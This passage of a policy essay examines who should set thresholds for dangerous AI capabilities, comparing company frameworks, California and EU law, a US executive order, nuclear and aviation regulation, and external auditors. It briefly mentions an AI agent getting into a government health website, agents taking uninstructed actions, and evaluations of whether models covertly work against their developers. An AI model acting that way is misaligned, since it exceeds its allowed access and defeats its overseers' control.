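The example shows why the two scores usually need different tests. Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but only success on a hard, realistic test is good evidence that the model has it. STREAM assesses only reporting, so a company could choose a careless cut score and still get full marks for explaining it. The Frontier Model Forum is also less sure that companies should always set their methods in advance, because testers often discover flaws in a new test only when they run it.

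A more direct measure is an uplift multiple, the success rate of people with the model divided by the success rate of people without it. In the laboratory trial described earlier, the multiple for finishing the core tasks was about 0.8. With so few successes, one person's result can change the multiple substantially. It would have been almost 1 if one fewer person in the internet-only group had finished.

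To choose a cut score on this scale, a company has to know how much risk a given multiple adds. Suppose that N beginners a year try to start an epidemic, that each would have a chance p of succeeding without AI, and that a model multiplies this chance by u. If the model doesn't tempt more people to try, it adds roughly this much to the yearly risk:

N × p × (u − 1)

The hypothetical risk threshold used earlier was an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. If there are 10 attempts a year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the model reaches that threshold when u is 2, so the cut score is a doubling of the success rate. With 40 attempts a year, the model reaches the threshold when u is only 1.25.

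A laboratory trial can estimate u, although the organisers remove some of the obstacles a real attacker would face, such as getting hold of materials. It doesn't measure N, and p depends on conditions outside the laboratory. A developer's access to its own model doesn't help much in estimating N or p. The Forum says that an estimate of risk needs, among other things, the number of potential attackers, their intentions and their real-world chances of success, and that there is no agreed method for combining them.

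Few published thresholds contain a figure. The clearest ones that do are for models that speed up AI research. One of OpenAI's thresholds is met when a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes one-fifth as long as it did in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Google DeepMind's second framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the company later removed that figure. A company would have to judge whether it had reached these thresholds from its own records rather than from a test score. This supports the claim that developers have the best information, but it also makes it harder for anyone else to check whether a company is keeping its promise.

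### Laws that leave the level to the company

California and the European Union now require developers to have thresholds but don't say where to set them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess risk thresholds and apply safeguards, and review it every year. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of the models, normally every three months.

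The law specifies the kind of harm the framework must address. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. This sets the severity part of a risk threshold, but for likelihood, the California State Assembly's summary of the bill has only the words "foreseeable and material". Each company therefore decides what likelihood of such a disaster is acceptable, and which abilities would make it too likely. An earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General make rules, but the final version replaced this with recommendations from the Department of Technology to the legislature, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

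The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. It must then give the EU's AI Office its framework, which must meet set criteria for managing risk. As in California, the company chooses the level of risk it will accept.

*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on how to carry out SB 53, explains why a state might choose this arrangement. Legislators could lock in bad rules by setting detailed ones now, or leave people exposed by waiting. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. The state can then use what it learns when it writes the next law. A year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues still treat some basic questions as California's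 to decide, including how detailed a framework has to be. They also say the state needs more capacity to evaluate models. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

SB 53 is weak on checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), written before the law took effect, that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies comply. It expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

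The penalties may also encourage vagueness. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and Stelling and colleagues say that this covers violations of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what would count as one. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. If the fine has any effect, it gives companies a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate. A prosecutor would find it much easier to prove that a company ignored a cut score of 60% than that it ignored "meaningful uplift".

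California may not keep this arrangement. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* supports the plan but notes that none of it is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December.

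### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

A published threshold can bind a company only if someone can tell whether the company has kept to it. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, examined how far the twelve frameworks meet that condition. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the group would score 54%.

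One criterion was whether the framework gives numerical thresholds for the level of risk at which stronger safeguards become necessary:

| Score for numerical thresholds | Companies |
|---|---|
| 25% | Amazon, Anthropic, Magic, OpenAI |
| 10% | G42, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| 0% | Cohere, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA |

On this scale, 25% means that a framework partly addresses the matter and gives few details. So four companies had begun to define measurable triggers, but none had a full set. Scores were higher for thresholds described in words, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each at 50%. No company scored above 10% for numerical safeguard targets, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None said how probable a severe harm would have to be to become unacceptable, or described a proper process for deciding that.

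The study has limits. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a careful company would do badly if its framework was vague, and a precise threshold would score well even if it was set far too high. They deliberately chose an aspirational standard, and low scores are unsurprising in a field this young. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version they scored and removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The argument from commitment still fails, because the documents alone were enough to show that outsiders can't check most of the promises.

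Developers can reply that precise numbers would be premature. Nuclear engineers can estimate risks from decades of component failures, while AI developers have no such record and rely largely on expert opinion. A company that commits to a poor number may end up focusing on meeting the number instead of managing the risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework whose purpose is to help a company learn. The reply is reasonable, but it gives up most of the claim that the threshold binds the company, and others have less reason to rely on a threshold that the developer is free to reinterpret.

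### Similar models on different sides

If every company sets its own thresholds, two equally capable models can get different verdicts. Companies and public bodies don't even agree on how bad a harm has to be before it counts as extreme:

| Source of the definition | Deaths | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| xAI | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
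| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

A company with a high threshold may still act early, so these definitions don't show which company is more cautious. The thresholds for AI research come closer to conflicting directly. A model that made research three times as fast would have passed the twofold threshold in Google DeepMind's earlier framework but not OpenAI's fivefold threshold. OpenAI has more than one level of threshold, though, and a lower one might apply.

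Companies also differ over what they compare a model with. When the Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members in 2025, Anthropic compared the risk of an unsafeguarded model to what was possible in 2023. Meta asked whether a model enabled something that existing tools, including other companies' models, did not. Suppose beginners succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time with the tools of 2023, and a rival then releases a model that raises this to 20%. Two other companies each build a model that also gives 20%, and both use a doubling as their cut score. The one that compares its model with the tools of 2023 finds a doubling and adds safeguards, while the one that compares its model with what is already available finds no uplift and adds none.

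Another problem with the moving comparison is what the Forum calls risk creep. If five models in a row each raise the success rate by a fifth over the one before, no single model comes near a doubling, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.5. A fixed baseline would catch this, but the Forum objects that it could hold back careful developers while careless ones go ahead, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

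Some frameworks let a rival's behaviour affect a company's safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer has released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then publicly disclose the change, and still keep stronger safeguards than the rival. Anthropic's framework at the time had a similar clause. These conditions limit the effect, but one company's lax threshold can still give another a reason to loosen its own.

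The developers have a good answer to part of the objection. A model that only vetted customers can use poses less risk than an equally capable one that anyone can download, so the two should sometimes get different verdicts. But this argument applies to the second kind of threshold, which accounts for safeguards and the form of release, and doesn't explain why companies should disagree about whether the ability itself is dangerous. For that, the Forum looks to common industry practices. It suggests that companies share information about their safeguards and promise to be at least as strict as the current norm, which would help only if the norm were strict enough.

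The Forum says that deciding how much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit, requires public debate and "appropriate governance structures". It does not claim that developers should make the final decision. It also admits that its guidance on testing doesn't explain in detail how to tell when a capability has become worrying enough to need more safeguards. Its members go further in practice, since each already decides both matters for itself.

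## The case for thresholds set by government

The argument for letting governments set thresholds starts with who bears the risk. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the people who die will have earned nothing from the model and had no say in its release. On this view, someone accountable to the people at risk should decide how much risk is acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let others contribute to the standards but give government the final authority to set and enforce them. The group says that over the past year developers have weakened their safety commitments and allegedly reinterpreted requirements they had set for themselves.

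One argument for government thresholds is that a company may not count all the losses its decisions cause. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, but the company responsible would go bankrupt after losing $100 billion. The rule A / (A + M) sets the threshold, where A is the cost of delay and M is the loss from a disaster. If a delay costs the company $1 billion and it counts only its own losses, it should restrict the model once the probability of danger exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. A government that counts the whole $1 trillion and the same cost of delay gets 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. But the public also loses something when a useful model arrives late. If that loss raises A to $10 billion, the government's threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1% again. The argument therefore supports counting everyone's losses, but it doesn't establish that a government would be stricter than a company.

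The other part of the case is about authority, and it applies even if a company weighs everyone's losses perfectly. Voters can remove a government, courts can overturn a regulator's decision, and regulators often have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. The public has no comparable power over a company's thresholds. This argument depends on those procedures, so a government that sets a threshold in private and gives no reasons has a much weaker claim to be acting for the people at risk.

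### Limits on risk in nuclear power and aviation

Britain's nuclear regulator publishes limits of this kind. It considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a nuclear site unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. In a group of 10,000 people, the upper limit corresponds to an average of one death a year and the lower limit to one a century.

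A public inquiry into a new power station at Sizewell recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear safety, publish the levels of risk it would tolerate. The Executive proposed these limits in 1988, when a British person's yearly risk of dying on the roads was roughly 1 in 10,000, and revised them in 1992 after hearing comments.

The operator estimates the risk in a safety case, which sets out what could go wrong, how often and with what consequences. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which has since taken over the regulator's role, checks the safety case and decides whether to allow the work. Its inspectors use the limits as guidance. The main legal duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so an operator can't defend a plant just by showing that it meets the upper limit.

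The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires each possible catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to have a probability below 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or about one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number they describe as arbitrary in their own guidance, and divided this 1-in-10-million limit equally among them.

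The limit is very strict. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 90 million flight-hours, and a failure with a probability exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of happening even once. The manufacturer estimates the probabilities by testing components and analysing how their failures could combine. The FAA reviews these estimates but delegates some of the checking to the manufacturer's staff.

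In both industries, the company does most of the measuring and a public body sets the limit. The limit is on the risk of harm, so the company can choose how to meet it. A government could divide the work the same way for AI, but it would have less data. Aviation regulators could use the record of airliner accidents to calculate how much risk the public already tolerated. An AI company that had to show it kept the yearly risk of an epidemic below some figure would have to guess how many people would try to cause one.

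### Governments' first thresholds for AI

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to set their own thresholds. In a joint statement there, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify when the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. Their examples included helping people make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but it ended without agreed thresholds.

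A shared threshold would have dealt with a gap in the argument from legitimacy, which is that many of the people at risk from an American model can't vote in American elections. Australia has since had a small example of this, when an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) got into a government health website there. On 10 November 2026, the Australian government published the recommendations of its review of the incident and announced plans for mandatory rules and a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not yet said which models or companies the rules will cover.

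Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. But the threshold only determines which companies have to manage systemic risk, and each company still chooses how much of it to accept.

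De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that computing power appeals to regulators because they can measure it, developers can predict it before training starts, and it requires expensive hardware. But a developer can plan its training to stay under the threshold, better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same computation, and cheap extra training can greatly change what a finished model can do. Like Koessler and colleagues, De Mooy would therefore use computing power only as a first filter. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that both computing thresholds and companies' frameworks mostly concern developers' duties rather than which customers may use a dangerous capability.

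Britain has concentrated on measurement. Its AI Security Institute has tested advanced models for three years, but the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. This is almost the reverse of British nuclear regulation, where the state sets the limit and leaves most of the measuring to the operator.

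### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find serious flaws in widely used software. The order's section on AI models deals only with their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and "determine the threshold" at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

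The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives this work to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They must consult several other bodies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

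It is less clear who has the final say, and on what. The sentence immediately after the words about the threshold is "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with other officials. "Determination" could mean choosing the threshold or ruling on a particular model.

Press and legal accounts differ on whether the NSA sets the threshold or decides which models cross it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says that the NSA will set the threshold. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) says that the three agencies' benchmarking process determines the threshold and the NSA Director decides whether each model crosses it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) also says that the NSA rules on individual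 systems. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says that the agencies determine the threshold and the Director makes "such determinations", a plural that suggests rulings on many models. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes the designation as "controlled by" the Director, which fits either reading.

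| Task | If "determination" means the threshold | If it means the ruling on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Set the threshold | NSA Director | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Rule on a given model | "The Federal Government", with no official named | NSA Director |
| Accounts closest to this reading | Tom's Hardware | Hickok, Washington Technology, Skadden |

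The first reading follows the grammar more closely, but it makes the Director responsible for a task the order has just assigned to three agencies jointly. The order's next paragraph gives some support to the second reading, because it uses "determine" for deciding whether a model meets the designation. Tom's Hardware and Washington Technology also list NIST among the builders of the benchmark, although the order only requires the builders to consult NIST. The difference matters because NIST is a civilian standards body and the NSA is an intelligence agency.

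Taking part is voluntary for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order creates no authority for compulsory licensing and requires no particular safeguards for covered models. The order would let a company release a model unchanged a month after learning that it is over the threshold.

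On either reading, the NSA helps build the test and has at least a share in setting the threshold. On the second reading, its Director also rules on each model. The order requires consultation, but the officials it names all serve in the same administration. The order thus moves these tasks into government without separating them. In the US national school assessment, by contrast, a federal agency is responsible for the test and an independent board sets the achievement levels.

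The order also differs from nuclear and aviation regulation in which decisions it reserves for government. British and American regulators set the acceptable risk and let companies do most of the measurement. Under the order, officials build the test and set the cut score, but the order does not state how much risk they should accept. The argument from legitimacy is strongest for the risk threshold, which depends on values, and weakest for the cut score, which depends on technical knowledge. An intelligence agency may also have its own reasons for wanting early access to a model that is good at hacking, and those could affect where it sets the cut score.

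### The order in practice, June to December 2026

The government restricted two companies' models before it had finished the framework. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. De Mooy puts the shutdown at nineteen days. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

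The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI may well have agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. But the export controls were a separate action by a different department, so these events show little about how the classified threshold works, although they show that the government could hold back a model without a finished threshold.

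The administration completed the framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites a Politico report that the framework would apply only to the most advanced American models.

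In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) included which models it covers among the unanswered questions in *The Many Open Questions*.

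The government's later public measures have also been voluntary, and they concern how companies control their models. On 16 October, NIST's AI centre, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for dealing with AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend starting or resuming a training run only if the organisation's senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. This lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

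On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed a separate White House accord on self-regulation in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The reported milestones don't include a level of capability or risk at which a company would have to hold a model back.

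### Secrecy, discretion and expertise

Hickok accepts that a classified benchmark makes it harder for adversaries to work out which attacks the government can detect, but she objects that the order provides almost no oversight. Congress does not receive an unclassified summary, the Government Accountability Office has no role, and the public can't obtain the criteria or the results through freedom of information requests. People outside government therefore can't check whether officials apply the same threshold to every company. De Mooy says the administration also reportedly told its main civilian AI testing centre, days after the order, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

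This objection weakens the argument from legitimacy more than it weakens the case for testing. The agencies may be running excellent tests and may have chosen a sensible threshold, but the public can't approve or reject a level of risk it doesn't know about.

Critics with quite different politics have objected to how much discretion the order leaves to officials. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval system. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned that letting the government help choose which firms get early access could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, and was suing to overturn the Defense Department's decision to label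 it a supply chain risk.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, grants that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. But without published criteria, an outsider can't tell a security decision from retaliation. This also hurts honest officials, who can't show that they treated a company fairly. The same problem affects early access. De Mooy says that about 100 organisations have early access and that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. The Center gives the hypothetical example of an administration that, before an election, counts one party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the other's.

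Another objection is that governments don't know enough. Semafor argues that most knowledge about AI safety is in the private sector, and that the secrecy may not be hiding much. In June, Washington Technology reported that the Tech Force, the federal programme the order uses to recruit cybersecurity specialists, had taken on only ten people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the main requirements of a proposed federal framework relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist.

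The objection is weaker for cyberattacks than for other dangers, because finding and exploiting software flaws is part of the NSA's ordinary work. It is stronger for loss of control, where the Institute for Security and Technology says even the metrics are missing. Nuclear and aviation regulators also need only enough expertise to challenge a company's estimate, which takes fewer people than producing every estimate themselves. A government that builds the benchmark as well as setting the threshold takes on more of the work it is least equipped to do.

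### Publishing the threshold and hiding the test

De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds and keeping the tests classified, as the US government has done in export control. For decades, the government has published the limits on encryption key length and computing power beyond which restrictions applied, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, De Mooy wants it to publish the kinds of capability that bring a model under the rules, the standard of evidence and the process for deciding. A developer should be able to predict before training finishes whether its model will need a review.

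She also wants limits on the review itself. It would have a maximum length, and if time ran out, the developer could release the model. The government could approve a release, attach conditions, limit who gets the model, delay it for a fixed period to gather more evidence, or restrict it under a named law. Officials would have to explain their decision in writing, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. Each year, the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

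The comparison with export control is imperfect. A company can count the bits in an encryption key, so it knows exactly whether the key exceeds a published limit. A capability threshold might instead be a performance standard, such as whether a model can take over a typical company's network without human help. A developer that can't see the classified test won't know exactly which results would meet that standard.

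Professional examinations are a closer analogy. A bar candidate knows the pass mark and can practise on sample questions, but the examiners keep the live questions secret. Similarly, the agencies could publish the capability threshold with some retired test tasks and give each developer its own score. Developers could then compare the government's tests with their own. A public threshold would still give them a reason to stop just short of it, and officials would have to revise it as models and methods changed.

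The rule that a model is released when time runs out is harder to defend in every case. It protects companies from endless delay, but it also means that a slow or understaffed agency will miss dangers. Under the rule for weighing errors, releasing an unfinished case makes sense only if the remaining probability of danger is below A / (A + M). For a model that might help someone cause an epidemic, that threshold could be very small. De Mooy would still let the government restrict such a model if it identified a legal authority and stated its reasons.

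### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes making government thresholds broader and public. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners inside AI companies would then verify the safeguards.

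This divides the work more clearly than the executive order does, since different people would define the levels and check the safeguards. The proposal is modeled on two existing systems that work differently. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much of each radioactive material they hold, so an operator can compare its stock with published quantities. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels, each with its own laboratory precautions. Matching a pathogen to a level takes judgment about how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists.

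AI models are more like pathogens, because there is no single quantity to measure. But a pathogen's properties usually change little while a laboratory works with it, whereas a developer can move a model up a level within weeks by adding tools or further training. The agencies could probably describe the levels in six months. Turning the descriptions into cut scores would take longer, especially for loss of control.

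When agencies choose safeguards for each level, they also decide how much risk is acceptable, even if they never state a figure. Congress could make part of that decision itself. The US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk in much the same terms as California's law, but neither gives a figure for likelihood. The British nuclear limits do, so anyone who thinks 1 in 10,000 is too high can tell the regulator.

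## The case for dividing the roles among independent bodies

Most safety frameworks leave a company to build the tests, run them, set the thresholds and judge its own model, and Executive Order 14409 gives most of the same work to a few agencies in one administration. People who want to divide the roles object to both arrangements because anyone who does all four tasks can get the verdict they want by picking an easy test, putting little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities, setting a high threshold or interpreting an ambiguous result generously.

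Giving the tasks to separate bodies makes this harder, but each body could still change the verdict alone. Suppose an independent panel sets the threshold at a score of 60%, and a model would score 70% with thorough elicitation. If the developer runs the test carelessly and gets 50%, the model stays under the threshold even though the threshold hasn't changed. An independent threshold therefore also needs some independent check on the measurement. The available arrangements differ mainly in which tasks they take away from the developer.

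### What experts said in 2024

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, most of them from a network that advises the OECD on AI policy, 166 took part in the autumn of 2024.

| Task | Who should do it | Mean answer |
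|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds | AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| Set thresholds | AI companies alone for now, governments later | -1.03 |
| Set thresholds | Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Set thresholds | Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Set thresholds | Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Verify whether a system exceeds them | AI companies | 0.79 |
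| Verify whether a system exceeds them | State actors | 0.89 |
| Verify whether a system exceeds them | Accredited third parties | 1.28 |

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds had the least support in the survey. Experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (mean 1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54).

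The experts seem much happier for companies to verify than to set thresholds, but some of that gap is due to the wording. Three of the statements about setting thresholds gave the job "solely" to one party, while those about verification let respondents approve of several parties at once. The statement about panels was also easy to agree with because it included nearly everyone and left open who would have the final vote. No statement covered whether one body should be allowed to do both jobs, so the survey supports dividing them only indirectly.

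Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. Every question was optional, and only about 127 people answered the ones on who should set thresholds. Roughly a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in the private sector. Respondents may have understood terms such as "capability threshold" differently. The survey also had no direct question on whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, which may have made thresholds look more desirable than some respondents thought they were.

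### Checking against someone else's standard

Financial reporting divides the work in a way many people would like to copy. In the United States, one body writes the accounting rules, a company prepares its accounts, and an outside auditor checks the accounts against the rules. The auditor can refuse to approve the accounts but can't change how the rules define profit. Another body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors.

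*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar system for AI. Private auditors would get secure access to a developer's confidential information, verify its claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would accredit these auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

The proposal describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The near-term goal for leading companies is the second level, where auditors use more confidential information and examine the whole company rather than one model. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so a company can currently pass an audit while hiding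 important evidence.

A second check is most useful when its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. Suppose a company's own testers miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, and so do the auditors. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If the auditors only reread the company's test results, they will probably repeat its mistakes, and both will miss the model close to 20% of the time. Auditors therefore need to run some tests of their own.

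Even with a perfect audit, the public learns only whether a company meets a standard. Some of the standards in this proposal are the company's own policies, so a company with a very lax threshold could do well against them. The proposal would also have auditors compare practices with regulations and the industry's best practice, and choose their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's. This makes an audit harder to game, but it gives the auditor part of the threshold setter's job. For example, if a framework mentions only "PhD level proficiency in biology", an auditor who chooses the cut score for that level is setting part of the threshold.

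### Private verifiers in California

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, recommended that independent parties check companies' safety claims. On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about who those parties could be.

One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Once designated, a verifier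 sends the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write standards for assessing AI models, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. These would have included minimum standards based on the law and more demanding ones based on emerging best practice. The final law has no commission. The agency decides who is qualified to verify, and verifiers propose what to measure, but neither is required to state how much risk is acceptable.

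The other law, AB 1405, covers audits of whether a company's internal controls meet state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer these audits. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work, and from assigning an audit to anyone who worked for the company on the same matter in the past 12 months. The audit report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The auditor gives the report to the company, and the law doesn't require either to publish it.

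Together with SB 53, the laws divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it in California |
|---|---|
| Set risk and capability thresholds | The developer |
| Propose tests and metrics for an independent assessment | The verifier |
| Decide who qualifies as a designated verifier | Government Operations Agency |
| Audit compliance with state law | A registered auditor |
| Decide whether to release the model | The developer |

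An auditor who checks compliance with SB 53 will largely check whether a company has kept promises it wrote itself. SB 813 doesn't require a developer to hire a verifier. A developer who dislikes one verifier's metrics could look for another with less strict metrics, unless the agency's criteria prevent it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months, where they can watch training and question staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the White House accord that month included a broader pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

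On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims. One is that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers. Another is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Apollo will get unreleased models, training data and computing power for its own tests.

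Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

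Under these terms, an outsider does a substantial share of the measuring, and unfavorable findings get some protection, but OpenAI still decides what to do with the results. thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise because each group gets only the access its assessment needs.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and has given employee-level access to six people from METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. METR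 is also there at Anthropic's invitation, without the legal powers of the regulators that bank examiners work for.

A company can also keep control of when outsiders must be involved. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy requires independent review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". The redaction test is another threshold that the company applies to itself.

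### Who controls a benchmark

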